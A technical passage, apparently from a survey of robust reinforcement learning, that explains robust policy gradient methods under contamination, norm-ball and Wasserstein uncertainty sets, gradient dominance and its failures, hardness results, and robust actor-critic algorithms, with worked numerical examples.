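In Grand-Clément's small model, action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and action 2 with probability 1−p. If p can only be 0 or 1, a policy that takes action 1 with probability x reaches the good state with probability x when p = 1 and 1−x when p = 0, so its robust return is proportional to min(x, 1−x). This function rises with slope 1 up to x = ½ and then falls with slope −1. At x = ½ both values of p are worst cases, and the function has no gradient.

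A subgradient at such a point is any vector g for which J(θ) + g·h bounds J(θ+h) from above, up to an error much smaller than h. (In maximisation problems, "supergradient" is the stricter term.) At x = ½, every number from −1 to 1 qualifies. An algorithm usually picks one of the tied models and follows its gradient, which may reduce the worst-case return. For example, with the slope of 1 and a step of 0.1, the policy moves from x = 0.5 to 0.6, and the guaranteed probability of the good state drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

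The slopes also stay large right up to the kink, so the steps have to shrink. With a constant step of 0.1, a policy that starts at x = 0.43 alternates between 0.43 and 0.53 forever. For contamination sets, Wang and Zou prove that the robust return is differentiable almost everywhere. The exceptions still matter, because maximising a minimum tends to push the policy towards points where several models tie. In this example, the best policy is exactly at the kink.

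*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact method that never lowers the robust return. With finitely many states and actions, the robust return is the minimum of finitely many smooth functions, one per model, because a worst distribution exists at one of the corners of the Wasserstein ball. Its slope in any direction is the lowest slope among the models tied for worst. The method solves a linear program for the direction whose lowest slope, over all models close to the worst, is as high as possible. If no direction improves the return under all of these models, the method narrows the tolerance for "close". It approaches points from which no small move improves the robust return. However, the number of models can be enormous because near-ties at different times, states and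 actions multiply, so twenty two-way ties give about a million models.

### Contamination sets: restarting from the worst state

Wang and Zou derive an explicit gradient for contamination sets. They minimise cost, but in terms of reward the robust Q-function satisfies

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ(1−ρ) E_P₀[V(s′)] + γρ min V.

Let s_min be the state with the lowest value. Differentiating V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) gives

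∇V(s) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a) + γ(1−ρ) E[∇V(s′)] + γρ ∇V(s_min),

where the expectation is over the policy and the nominal model. Now let B(s) be the expected sum of the terms Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a) along a nominal trajectory from s, with discount γ(1−ρ) instead of γ. Repeated substitution expresses ∇V(s) through B(s) and ∇V(s_min). Setting s = s_min then determines the unknown ∇V(s_min), and the result is

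∇V(s) = B(s) + γρ/(1−γ) · B(s_min).

The worst-case process follows the nominal model but jumps to the worst state, s_min, at random times. The second term accounts for everything after the first jump and is often the larger one. For example, at γ = 0.95 and ρ = 0.2, trajectories that start in s_min carry 79% of the total weight. When several states tie for the lowest value, using any one of them as s_min gives a subgradient.

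To remove the kinks, Wang and Zou replace min V by a soft minimum,

−(1/σ) log Σₛ exp(−σV(s)),

which is below the true minimum by at most log|S|/σ. The gradient keeps its form, except that B(s_min) becomes a weighted average of B(s) over all states, with weights proportional to exp(−σV(s)). A softmax average of the values would look simpler, but then the Bellman operator would no longer be a contraction.

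Smoothing involves a trade-off between accuracy and step size. With 500 states and the same γ and ρ, it can lower robust values by up to 23.6/σ. For rewards between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 20, so the bound is uninformative at σ = 1, and guaranteeing an error below 0.1 requires σ of about 240. But the gradient can change faster as σ grows, which forces smaller steps. For policies stored in a table, Wang and Zou's bound on the number of steps to accuracy ε is of order ε⁻³, compared with ε⁻² without robustness. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses the smoothing, on the grounds that the plain subgradient is less stable and its convergence harder to describe.

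The exact gradient requires robust values and state occupancies, which a learner has to estimate. Wang and Zou's actor-critic version does this with samples from the nominal model:

1. Train a critic on the targets r + γ(1−ρ)Q(s′,a′) + γρ min V. For contamination sets, one sampled next state gives an unbiased target.
2. Start a trajectory from ν and stop it at each step with probability 1−γ(1−ρ). Compute Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a) at the state where it stops, and divide by the stopping probability.
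3. Do the same from the state to which the critic gives the lowest value, and multiply the result by γρ/(1−γ).
4. Add the two results, average over many pairs of trajectories, and update θ.

Step 3 requires a simulator that can start in any chosen state. With a neural critic, it also requires a search for the state with the lowest estimated value, which may return a state whose value the critic underestimates instead of the true worst state.

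Wang and Zou test their methods on Garnet problems, which are small randomly generated decision processes, and on Taxi, a standard gridworld. The robust gradient reached a much better worst-case return than the ordinary one for ρ above zero, and the two performed alike at ρ = 0. Smoothing with σ = 1 gave poor policies, while larger values of σ came close to the unsmoothed method. With small neural networks for both policy and critic, the robust method again beat ordinary actor-critic on a problem with 30 states and 20 actions. On Taxi it also beat robust adversarial reinforcement learning, where a second trained agent chooses the next state with probability ρ. All these scores are robust values, estimated by learned critics, for the same contamination set used in training. They show that the method improves its own objective, but give little evidence of how it handles other changes in the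 environment.

### Norm balls: correcting the nominal occupancy

Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, measure the distance between distributions by a norm, such as the sum of absolute differences (ℓ₁) or the Euclidean length (ℓ₂). In the (s,a)-rectangular case, the worst kernel is

P\*(s′|s,a) = P₀(s′|s,a) − ρ u(s′).

The vector u adds up to zero, has length 1 in the chosen norm, and is positive at states with high robust values and negative at states with low ones. For ℓ₂ it is the robust value function minus its mean, divided by the length of that difference. For ℓ₁ it is ½ at the best state, −½ at the worst and zero elsewhere. The robust Q-function satisfies

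Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E_P₀[V(s′)] − γρ κ(V),

where κ(V) measures the spread of the values. For ℓ₁ it is half the difference between the highest and lowest value.

The same u applies to every state-action pair, so under any policy the adversary changes the transition matrix by a matrix of rank one, a column times a row. A standard identity for inverting such matrices then gives the worst-case occupancy in terms of the nominal one, and the robust gradient becomes

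∇J(θ) = Σₛ (d₀(s) − c(s)) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a).

Here d₀ is the nominal occupancy and c the correction. If the radius is the same for every pair, the general formula for c simplifies to

c(s) = γρ/(1−γ) · dᵤ(s),

where dᵤ is the nominal occupancy with u in place of the starting distribution ν. Since u has negative entries, dᵤ is a difference between two occupancies. For ℓ₁, subtracting the correction removes visits that follow a start in the best state and adds visits that follow a start in the worst.

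For example, consider a good state G and a bad state B. The system starts in G, and the next state is B with probability 0.1, regardless of the current state and action. Let γ = 0.95, and let the ℓ₁ radius be 0.4, which is a total-variation radius of 0.2. The nominal occupancies of G and B are 18.1 and 1.9. Subtracting the correction, which is 3.8 for G and −3.8 for B, gives worst-case occupancies of 14.3 and 5.7. B therefore has three times as much weight in the robust gradient as it does on nominal trajectories.

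With equal radii, the correction is the only difference from the ordinary gradient. The penalty γρκ(V) is the same for every state-action pair, so a policy's robust Q-function is its ordinary Q-function minus a constant. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, because the action probabilities sum to 1 and their derivatives therefore sum to 0. A learner that used the robust critic but kept the nominal occupancy would follow exactly the ordinary policy gradient.

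Computing the correction takes one more occupancy calculation, from u instead of ν. With S states and A actions, the cost per iteration is of order S²A log(1/ε) for accuracy ε, the same as for an ordinary policy gradient. Finding the worst kernels by general convex optimisation costs on the order of S⁴A log(1/ε). Kumar and colleagues timed their method on random models, taking the ordinary gradient as 1:

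| States, actions | Correction formula, ℓ₁ | Linear programming, ℓ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 1.4 | 326 |
| 100, 20 | 1.5 | 469 |
| 500, 50 | 1.3 | 925 |

Norms without a closed form for κ need a binary search, which raised the ratio to between 4 and 5 on the smallest problems and to 1.7 on the largest. The experiments measure only running time, not how well the resulting policies perform.

The formulas also hold for s-rectangular sets, where the penalty depends on the action probabilities, and they can include uncertain rewards. They do not extend readily to other distances, and Kumar and colleagues leave open whether a similar formula exists for divergences such as Kullback–Leibler.

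The formula is fast partly because it ignores the requirement that probabilities cannot be negative. In the earlier example, the risky action has next-state values 10, 6 and 0, and the safe action always leads to 6. With the same ℓ₁ radius of 0.4, the formula gives the correct worst case for the risky action, 5.4. For the safe action, it subtracts 0.2 from the probability of the best state, which was already zero, and gives 4.0 instead of 4.8. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such impossible models can make policies too conservative. Here the error also favours the risky action, whose advantage over the safe one remains 1.4, as in the nominal model, when the true robust advantage is only 0.6.

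### Wasserstein sets: moving each next state

For Wasserstein sets no such formula for the worst kernel exists, but the kernel can be constructed from the dual form. Hafsi and colleagues work with episodes of H steps and no discounting. At each step and each state-action pair, they find the penalty λ on moving probability that maximises the dual form. The best λ lies in a bounded interval because a very large λ makes the dual form very negative. Given this λ, each nominal next state s′ has a destination y\*(s′), the state y that minimises V(y) + λ d(s′,y)ᵖ, where V is the robust value function at the next step. If the reward depends on the next state, it is added to V(y). Moving the probability of each s′ to its destination produces the worst-case distribution.

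The gradient then follows from a second recursion that runs beside the one for the values. Let U_t(s) be the gradient of the robust value at step t, which has one entry per policy parameter. It is zero after the last step, and going backwards,

U_t(s) = E_a[ Q_t(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) + E_P₀[ U_{t+1}(y\*(s′)) ] ].

The first term is the effect of changing the current action probabilities. The second is the effect on later decisions, evaluated at the destination y\*(s′) instead of at s′. Expanding the recursion over all steps gives the ordinary policy gradient along worst-case trajectories.

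The actor-critic version approximates V and U by two neural networks and works backwards through the episode:

1. For a sampled pair (s,a), draw several next states from the nominal model and find the λ that maximises the dual form on this sample.
2. Find the destination of each sampled next state.
3. Fit the value network at s to the resulting robust Q-value.
4. Fit the sensitivity network at s to Q∇log π plus the average of U at the destinations.
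5. After reaching the first step, change θ in the direction of the average U over initial states.

This requires a lot of computation. Step 1 involves a minimisation over states for every sample and every trial value of λ. The sensitivity network needs one output per policy parameter, so a policy network with 100,000 weights would need a sensitivity network with 100,000 outputs. Maximising over λ on a small sample also causes the optimistic bias of plug-in estimates.

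The recursion for U assumes that the best λ and all destinations are unique. Hafsi and colleagues give sufficient conditions for continuous states, including convex rewards, an exponent p above 1 and a nominal distribution without point masses. With finitely many states, the assumption almost always fails because the dual form is piecewise linear in λ. If the best λ is unique and positive, it must be at a corner, where some next state has two equally good destinations. The only exception is when the radius is large enough to move all the probability to the worst state, so that the best λ is 0.

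The running example has this problem. With values 10, 6 and 0 on a line and ρ = 0.2, the optimal λ is 6, where the middle state can equally well stay or move to the worst state. The true worst case moves half of the middle state's probability, which gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A method that picks a single destination would wrongly average the derivatives with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 or of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Computing the worst distribution by a linear program and averaging U over it fixes this. Hafsi and colleagues prove that this gives the correct one-sided derivatives in finite problems even when several worst distributions tie, and they compute the tied sets exactly in their finite experiments.

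One of these experiments is a betting game with ten rounds. The state is the number of heads in the last ten coin tosses, and the player either bets on whether the next number will be higher or lower, or abstains. The ordinary policy abstains only at 5 heads. The policy learned with a Wasserstein radius of 0.5 abstains from 3 to 7 heads. With a radius of 1 it abstains from 2 to 8, and with a radius of 2 it always abstains. In simulations with biased coins, a larger radius lowered the profit when the bias was near its nominal value and improved the worst result.

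Over ten training runs on this game and an inventory problem, the learned policies matched exact robust dynamic programming except in the inventory problem at radius 2, where 7% of the actions differed. The neural version had only a rough check, on a control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs that falls outside the theory's assumptions. It learned a nearly linear policy, as in the known solution to a related problem.

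Hafsi and colleagues also tried dropping the second term of the recursion. The resulting policies differed from the exact solution in 62% to 64% of cases in the betting game and about 86% in the inventory problem. This is a weak test of robustness because the policy has separate parameters for every round, and without the second term, the update as described trains only those for the first round. A more informative comparison would keep the term but evaluate U at the nominal next states.

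### The wrong state frequencies on nominal trajectories

An ordinary actor-critic method that trains a robust critic but runs in the nominal environment uses the right Q-function but samples states with the wrong frequencies.

Adding rewards to the example with states G and B shows the effect. In G, action 1 gives 10 and action 2 gives 9. In B, action 1 gives 0 and action 2 gives 4. The policy does not distinguish between the states and takes action 1 with probability x in both. Raising x gains 1 per visit to G and loses 4 per visit to B. With the nominal occupancies, the gradient is 18.1 − 4 × 1.9 = 10.5, so the shortcut moves the policy towards x = 1. With the worst-case occupancies, the gradient is 14.3 − 4 × 5.7 = −8.5, so the robust gradient leads to x = 0. The robust return is 151.5 at x = 0 and 143 at x = 1, so the shortcut ends at the policy with the lowest robust return.

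The error matters because the two states share a parameter, as states do in a neural network. If every state had its own parameters, the occupancies would change the size of each state's contribution to the gradient but not its direction. Nominal trajectories could then still lead to a good policy, as long as they visited every state.

The three methods correct the frequencies differently. Wang and Zou add trajectories that start in the worst state, which requires a simulator that can start in any state. Kumar and colleagues subtract the correction c, calculated from a known nominal model. They see no clear way to estimate c without bias from samples alone, because the starting "distribution" u is partly negative and changes with the policy. Hafsi and colleagues leave the sampled trajectories unchanged and evaluate the derivatives at the moved next states, so they need several samples per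 state-action pair and a sensitivity network that is accurate at states the nominal model may rarely visit.

A learner with only nominal trajectories could weight each one by the ratio of its probability under the worst-case kernel to its probability under the nominal kernel. Each weight is a product of per-step ratios, so the variance of the weights can grow quickly with the number of steps. Reweighting also cannot account for states that the nominal model never reaches, where contamination and Wasserstein adversaries can send the agent.

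## When robust policy gradient finds the best policy

A gradient method stops at a policy that no small change improves. That policy is not guaranteed to be the best one, because the return is not concave in the policy: the probability of a trajectory is a product of the action probabilities at many steps. Ordinary policy gradient still reaches the best policy if every state has its own parameters and episodes can start in any state. Whether robust policy gradient reaches it also depends on the uncertainty set, and several published theorems on this question are wrong.

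### Gradient dominance

Suppose the policy is a table whose entries π(a|s) are themselves the parameters, which is called direct parameterisation. For one fixed kernel P, compare the current policy π with the best policy π\*. Let A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) be the advantage of an action over the current policy. A standard identity gives

J(π\*, P) − J(π, P) = Σₛ d\*(s) Σₐ π\*(a|s) A(s,a),

where d\* is the state occupancy of π\*. The gradient at π contains the same advantages, but it weights them by the occupancy d of π. Exchanging the weights costs at most a factor equal to the largest ratio d\*(s)/d(s). Since d\*(s) is at most 1/(1−γ) and d(s) is at least the starting probability ν(s), the result is

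J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ D · max over π′ of Σ (π′(a|s) − π(a|s)) g(s,a), with D = 1/((1−γ) min ν(s)).

In this gradient-dominance inequality, g is the gradient and the sum runs over all states and actions. The maximum on the right is the largest gain from any change of policy, as estimated from the gradient. A policy that falls well short of the best one must therefore have a noticeable slope in some direction, and the slope can be zero only at a best policy. The constant D can be large. With 500 equally likely starting states and γ = 0.95, D is 10,000, so a policy whose largest estimated gain is 0.0001 can still fall short of the best by 1.

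A small example shows why episodes must start in every state. From the start state, action 1 leads to state L and action 2 to state M. Action 1 earns 1 in L, action 2 earns ½ in M, and nothing else earns a reward. A policy that always takes action 2 never visits L, so the gradient there is zero. Switching to action 1 in the start state wouldn't help, because the policy would then take action 2 in L and earn nothing. The method is stuck at half the possible reward. If some episodes begin in L, the gradient first shifts the policy toward action 1 there, and then does the same in the start state. With a simulator, the designer can often arrange such starts.

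### Where rectangularity enters

Now let P be a worst model for π. The robust return of π\* is no higher than its return under P, so

J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ J(π\*, P) − J(π, P),

and the right-hand side is a gap in an ordinary problem. If P is the only worst model, the robust gradient is the gradient at P, and dominance follows with the same D. Rectangularity plays no part in this case.

When several models tie for worst, each one's gradient indicates a gain, but perhaps from a different change of policy. Any mixture of these gradients is also a subgradient, and it can be zero even if none of the gradients is. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, prove that this does no harm if the set is (s,a)-rectangular. The robust Q-function is then a lower bound on the Q-function of every worst model, and all worst models have the same state values if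 every state is a possible start. An action that beats the current policy according to the robust Q-function therefore beats it by at least as much in every worst model, so every mixture of the gradients indicates a gain from switching to that action. The proof extends to d-rectangular sets.

For s-rectangular sets, such a Q-function may not exist. In Grand-Clément's small model, the two slopes cancel at x = ½, but that happens to be the best policy. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) outlines an argument for convex s-rectangular sets that shrinks the set slightly so that the worst model becomes unique, then lets the shrinkage go to zero. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that dominance holds for s-rectangular sets but list the question as open.

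### A local optimum with only two models

Li also shows how dominance fails. In one of the examples, the learner moves twice. The first move is safe or bold. Then a red or green light comes on, and the learner chooses to go or to pass. The policy sees the light but does not remember the first move. The rewards are:

| First move | Go | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | −1 | 0 |
| Bold | 1 | −1 |

The two models differ only in which light follows which first move. In both, the bold move followed by going earns 1, and the safe move followed by passing earns 0. But no small change improves the safe policy. The bold move helps only if the learner already tends to go at the light that follows it, and in the other model that same light follows the safe move, where going loses 1. When the probability of the bold move is 1/3, the worst-case return is at best −1/3, however the learner responds to the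 lights. Every gradual path from the safe policy to the bold one passes through this probability, so the worst-case return must fall to −1/3 or lower along the way.

Kitamura and colleagues give an example with three states, two deterministic models and γ = 0.9, in which any state can be the starting state. One policy has a robust return of −0.505 and is a strict local maximum, although another policy achieves −0.1. Gradient steps of a small size η from the first policy never change any action probability by more than 3η.

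Policy gradient can still get stuck when the adversary is allowed to mix the two models. Suppose every uncertain transition follows the first model with probability λ and the second with probability 1−λ. Li's example can be extended with a branch that the learner cannot influence, where a large reward requires one transition that follows the first model and then one that follows the second. This branch adds an amount proportional to λ(1−λ) to the expected return, which is zero only when λ is 0 or 1. If the reward is large enough, the adversary avoids all mixtures, and the safe policy is again a local maximum.

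These examples refute a theorem in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2023), which claimed dominance for every compact uncertainty set. The proof finds an improving policy for each tied model and then replaces all these policies with a single vector, but the inequality in that step points the wrong way. An erratum to an earlier paper by Kitamura's group had acknowledged errors in both that paper's proof and the proof by Wang, Ho and Petrik, but it left open whether the theorem was true.

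For direct parameterisation, starts in every state and exact worst models, this is what is known:

| Uncertainty set | Does gradient dominance hold? |
|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular or d-rectangular | Yes |
| Any set with a single worst kernel for each policy | Yes |
| Only the rewards are uncertain | Yes |
| s-rectangular | Open |
| Non-rectangular in general | No |

### Double-loop robust policy gradient

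Wang and colleagues proposed their theorem to support an algorithm, Double-Loop Robust Policy Gradient (DRPG). The outer loop improves the policy, and the inner loop searches for a bad model:

1. Find a model Pₜ in the uncertainty set under which the return of the current policy πₜ is within εₜ of its minimum.
2. Take a gradient step, πₜ + α∇J(πₜ, Pₜ), and project the result onto the nearest valid action probabilities in each state.
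3. Reduce the tolerance so that εₜ₊₁ ≤ γεₜ, and return to step 1.
4. At the end, output the policy with the highest return J(πₜ, Pₜ) found along the way.

Early policies change quickly, so a rough inner search is enough. Later, errors in the inner search could make the policy cycle. But the schedule is strict. At γ = 0.95, the tolerance falls below 10⁻¹⁶ of its initial value after about 720 updates, so in a long run the inner search soon has to be exact to machine precision.

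To measure progress, the analysis cannot use the size of the gradient, which stays large right up to a kink. It uses the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of the robust return:

max over π′ of { J(π′) − ‖π′ − π‖² / (2c) }.

If the envelope's gradient is small, a nearly stationary policy is close by. With T updates and a step size proportional to 1/√T, the smallest gradient of the envelope is of order T^(−1/4), and dominance turns this into a bound on the shortfall. Reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ updates, compared with ε⁻¹ for the ordinary problem. Kitamura and colleagues recover this rate wherever they prove dominance. They leave open whether it can be improved, and their constants are enormous. With 10 equally likely starting states, 5 actions and γ = 0.95, the bound drops below the largest possible return, 20, only after about 10²⁹ updates. Tabular robust value iteration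 needs fewer than a hundred sweeps for the same problem.

For a rectangular set, the inner loop can run robust value iteration with the policy held fixed. It can also take projected gradient steps on the transition probabilities themselves. The adversary's problem is not convex either, but with a convex rectangular set it has its own dominance inequality, and on the order of ε⁻² steps suffice. For large problems, Wang and colleagues restrict the adversary to kernels of the form

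P(s′|s,a) ∝ P₀(s′|s,a) · exp(−w·φ(s′)/λ(s,a)),

which is the worst case for a Kullback–Leibler ball with the value function replaced by a linear one. They derive the gradient for w and λ but do not prove that the restricted search finds the worst model.

On random Garnet problems of three sizes, with 50 instances of each, DRPG's error relative to robust value iteration went to zero for both (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets. The s-rectangular results are consistent with the conjecture that dominance holds for those sets, but random problems may not contain the rare cases where it fails. On an inventory problem, DRPG with the restricted adversary reached a much better worst-case return than ordinary policy gradient, as expected, since only DRPG optimises that return.

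### The mirror-descent successor

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, generalise the outer step. Their method, DRPMD, keeps the double loop and the shrinking tolerance but can measure the distance between policies in other ways. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the update is

πₜ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₜ(a|s) · exp(αₜ Q(s,a)),

with Q computed under the current bad model. The probabilities stay valid without a projection. The state occupancy also drops out, because the method weights the distance in each state by the same occupancy as the gradient. A rarely visited state therefore learns as fast as any other. With the squared distance, the update becomes a projected step on Q.

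The paper states much faster rates than for DRPG, on the order of 1/ε updates for any compact set and log(1/ε) for s-rectangular sets. Neither result can be right as stated. The proof of the first relies on an inequality that is false whenever the update changes the policy. Its right-hand side is always zero because action probabilities sum to 1. Both theorems also require each step size to be at least 1/(1−γ) times the previous one, which is a factor of 20 at γ = 0.95. With such steps, the policy soon jumps to whichever action looks best against the latest model.

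Grand-Clément's small model, which is s-rectangular and has its best policy at x = ½, shows the problem. If the method starts at x = 0.6 with a step size of 1 and the squared distance, the next policy is x = 0.125, and from then on x alternates between 1 and 0. The guaranteed probability of the good state is 0.4, then 0.125, and then 0 forever, so the method never improves on its starting policy.

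For (s,a)-rectangular sets, large steps are less of a problem because some deterministic policy is optimal. An earlier mirror-descent method, which computes the exact robust Q-function for each update, converges to the best policy for these sets.

Under softmax parameterisation, the policy is π(a|s) ∝ exp(θ(s,a)), and the parameters can take any value. The gradient for θ(s,a) is d(s) π(a|s) A(s,a). Because it contains π(a|s), an action that has become very unlikely recovers slowly, even if it is the best one. Wang and colleagues state a shortfall after t updates of at most

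16M²S / ((1−γ)⁵ U² t),

for a constant step size of (1−γ)³/8. M bounds the ratio of state occupancies to starting probabilities, and U is a lower bound on the probability of the best action during training. The proof compares the t-th policy with a path of ordinary gradient steps against the t-th model that ends at the same parameters. This path has a different starting point for every t, so U may shrink as training goes on, and the proof does not rule that out. A constant step also cannot settle exactly at a kink, although at this step size the remaining error would be tiny.

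For the inner loop, the paper replaces projected gradient steps with transition mirror ascent, which applies the same kind of multiplicative update to the adversary's transition probabilities. For s-rectangular sets, the stated error falls by a constant factor per step, as in value iteration. A sample-based variant works with parameterised adversaries, including Gaussian mixtures for continuous states. In the reported experiments, the shrinking tolerance saves considerable time. The experiments also include Gaussian and neural policies, which the theorems do not cover.

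### The cost of giving up rectangularity

*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* points out that, with enough data, the smallest confidence region for an estimated kernel is an ellipsoid, which is not rectangular because it links the errors at different states. A rectangular set containing the ellipsoid must also include combinations of errors that the data make very unlikely. Robust value iteration on the ellipsoid would in effect solve the problem for the smallest s-rectangular set around it, and the resulting policy could be far too cautious.

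Computing the worst-case return of a single policy is strongly NP-hard, even if the uncertainty set is a polyhedron. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute it in time polynomial in the problem size and the number of accurate digits.

Li shows that with two models, finding the best policy is NP-hard, even though evaluating a policy only requires solving two systems of linear equations. The proof encodes the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. For each number, the policy determines which of the two models incurs that number as a penalty. The worse of the two totals equals half the overall sum only if an equal split exists. Randomising evenly would also equalise the totals, even without an equal split, so the construction adds a further penalty for that.

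Finding even an approximately best policy is hard in general. Kitamura and colleagues prove that with a finite list of models and rewards between 0 and 1, finding a policy within ε of the best is NP-hard for any ε below γ³/(2(1−γ)). At γ = 0.95, this threshold is about 8.6, while returns range from 0 to 20. They prove a similar result for (s,a)-rectangular transitions combined with a finite list of possible reward functions. It follows that deciding whether any policy satisfies several robust constraints at once is also NP-hard.

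*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* gives two ways to evaluate a policy when the uncertainty set is convex. The first is projected Langevin dynamics, which moves the model in the direction that lowers the return, adds random noise to escape local minima, and projects the result back onto the set. Its expected error relative to the true worst case is at most ε, but the number of steps in the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters. For a single run, the guarantee is only that the error is below 20ε with 95% probability.

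The second method is cheaper. It approximates the return by a linear function of the model, finds the model in the set that minimises this function, and moves part of the way towards it. After on the order of ε⁻² steps, the error is at most

δ_d · (2ε + δ_U).

The factor δ_d is the largest ratio between the occupancies of a state under two models, and the paper assumes that every state remains reachable from every other. The term δ_U measures how much more harm the adversary could do, to first order, if the set were enlarged to the smallest s-rectangular set containing it. It is zero for s-rectangular sets, where the method needs S³A times fewer steps than DRPG's inner loop (5,000 times fewer with 10 states and 5 actions). For other sets, more computation does not remove the error from δ_U, so the method may miss the worst model and make a policy look more robust than it is.

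The paper then combines evaluation with policy updates in an actor-critic algorithm, and claims that the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after on the order of ε⁻⁴ iterations. This claim depends on gradient dominance for non-rectangular sets. Dominance fails in the two-model example even when the set is convex, so small policy steps can get stuck there no matter how accurate the evaluation is. The evaluation results are unaffected because they do not depend on dominance in the policy.

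Some non-rectangular sets can be split into rectangular ones. Suppose the adversary has a total budget ρ, which limits the sum of the distances from the nominal model over all state-action pairs. For any fixed division of the budget among the pairs, the set is (s,a)-rectangular, and dynamic programming finds the worst case. Evaluating a policy then requires searching only over divisions of the budget, which means choosing one number per pair instead of a whole distribution. This search can still have local minima, and the split does not restore dominance for the policy.

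Another option is to make the worst model unique by adding a penalty (τ/2)‖P − P₀‖² to what the adversary minimises, as Kitamura and colleagues do. If the set is convex and τ is large enough, each policy has only one worst model, and dominance holds without rectangularity. But the required τ can be very large. With 10 states and γ = 0.95, the smoothness bound by Wang and colleagues requires a τ of about 1.5 million. Since the adversary can lower the return by at most 20, it would never move the whole kernel by more than about 0.005 in Euclidean distance, which leaves almost no robustness. A smaller penalty may work in a particular problem, but this would need to be verified. The penalty does not help with a finite list of models. Li proves that if the worst model in such a list is unique for every policy, it is the same model for all of them, so the problem is an ordinary one.

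### Policies with shared parameters

Even for (s,a)-rectangular sets, the dominance proof assumes that the policy can change its action in one state without changing its actions in other states. A neural policy cannot do this in general, and when it cannot, local optima appear even in an ordinary problem with a single known model.

Take the example with states L and M again, and let one number x be the probability of action 1 in all three states. Let 80% of episodes begin in the start state and 10% each in L and M, so that coverage is complete. With γ = 0.95, the return is

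0.76 · (x² + ½(1−x)²) + 0.1x + 0.05(1−x).

The return is 0.86 at x = 1 and 0.43 at x = 0, with a dip at x = 0.31. A gradient method that starts below 0.31 ends at x = 0 with half the available return. To improve, the policy would have to change its action in L while keeping it in M, but it can't because the same number controls both.

A larger network can distinguish states better, so local optima of this kind may become rarer, but neither rectangularity nor coverage rules them out. A convergence theorem for neural policies therefore has to assume some form of dominance. Without that assumption, it can guarantee only a policy that no small change to the parameters improves.

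## Actor-critic methods that learn the robust value from samples

An actor-critic method learns a value function and a policy together. In the robust version, every round has the same steps:

1. Run the current policy (the actor) in the nominal environment and record the transitions.
2. Fit the critic, an estimate of the policy's robust value, to robust targets computed from these transitions.
3. Use the critic to estimate the robust Q-function at the recorded state-action pairs, and make actions with high estimates more likely.
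4. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

The targets in step 2 are the main difficulty in a large problem. A contamination target requires finding the lowest value over all states, and a chi-square or Kullback–Leibler target requires finding dual variables for every state-action pair. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, avoid both searches by proposing two uncertainty sets whose worst case a learner can estimate without bias from one or a few nominal samples. Their algorithm, robust natural actor-critic (RNAC), is to their knowledge the first policy-based robust method with convergence guarantees under function approximation.

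### The double-sampling set

The double-sampling set contains every next-state distribution that an adversary can produce through the following procedure. For a given state-action pair, the procedure draws m next states from the nominal model, then picks one of them at random. The adversary sees the m candidates and may change the picking probabilities, as long as they stay within ρ of uniform. If the probabilities are left uniform, the result is a draw from the nominal model.

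With two candidates, the adversary picks the worse one with probability ½ + ρ, so ρ is at most ½. The target is

r + γ·[ ½(V(s′₁) + V(s′₂)) − ρ·|V(s′₁) − V(s′₂)| ].

On average, this subtracts ρ times the expected gap between the values of two independent next states. The learner needs no dual variable and uses only the two next states it draws, but it needs a simulator that can draw both from the same state-action pair.

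This is a plug-in estimate from a small batch. Such estimates were too optimistic for the usual sets, but this one is unbiased because the batch is part of the set's definition. However, the adversary is weaker. In the running example (values 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1), it raises the probability of the worst state from 0.1 to 0.136 with two candidates and ρ = 0.2, while the total-variation adversary raises it to 0.3. With m candidates, no next state can become more than m times as likely as in the nominal model. A state that the simulator never produces remains impossible, and in a deterministic simulator the candidates are identical, so the robustness disappears.

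The adversary's weakness helps the critic converge. Tamar and colleagues' condition limits the factor by which the adversary can increase any transition's probability. With two candidates this factor is at most 1 + 2ρ, so the condition holds with β = γ(1 + 2ρ) whenever ρ is below (1−γ)/(2γ). For total-variation, chi-square and Kullback–Leibler sets, Zhou and colleagues prove that no radius is small enough to guarantee the condition for every nominal model, even among models that mix quickly, because the adversary can always multiply the probability of a sufficiently rare transition while using almost none of the radius.

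They also wrongly state that the robust update is linear in the features if the nominal model is a linear MDP. The proof averages over the other m − 1 candidates and then treats the result as independent of the state and action, although those candidates come from the same state-action pair. The three actions from the section on linear models give a counterexample. At ρ = 0.2, the worst-case means are 6.78 for action 1 and 6 for action 2, so a linear function would give 6.39 for action 3, their equal mixture, but the correct value is 6.29. The convergence theorems still hold because they include a separate term for approximation error.

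### The metric set as a penalty on weights

The second set uses an integral probability metric, which measures the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in expectation over a chosen class of functions. Zhou and colleagues choose functions that are linear in the critic's features, φ(s)·ξ, with a coefficient vector ξ of length at most 1. The distance between P and P₀ is then simply the length of the difference between their average feature vectors:

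D(P, P₀) = ‖ E_P[φ] − E_P₀[φ] ‖.

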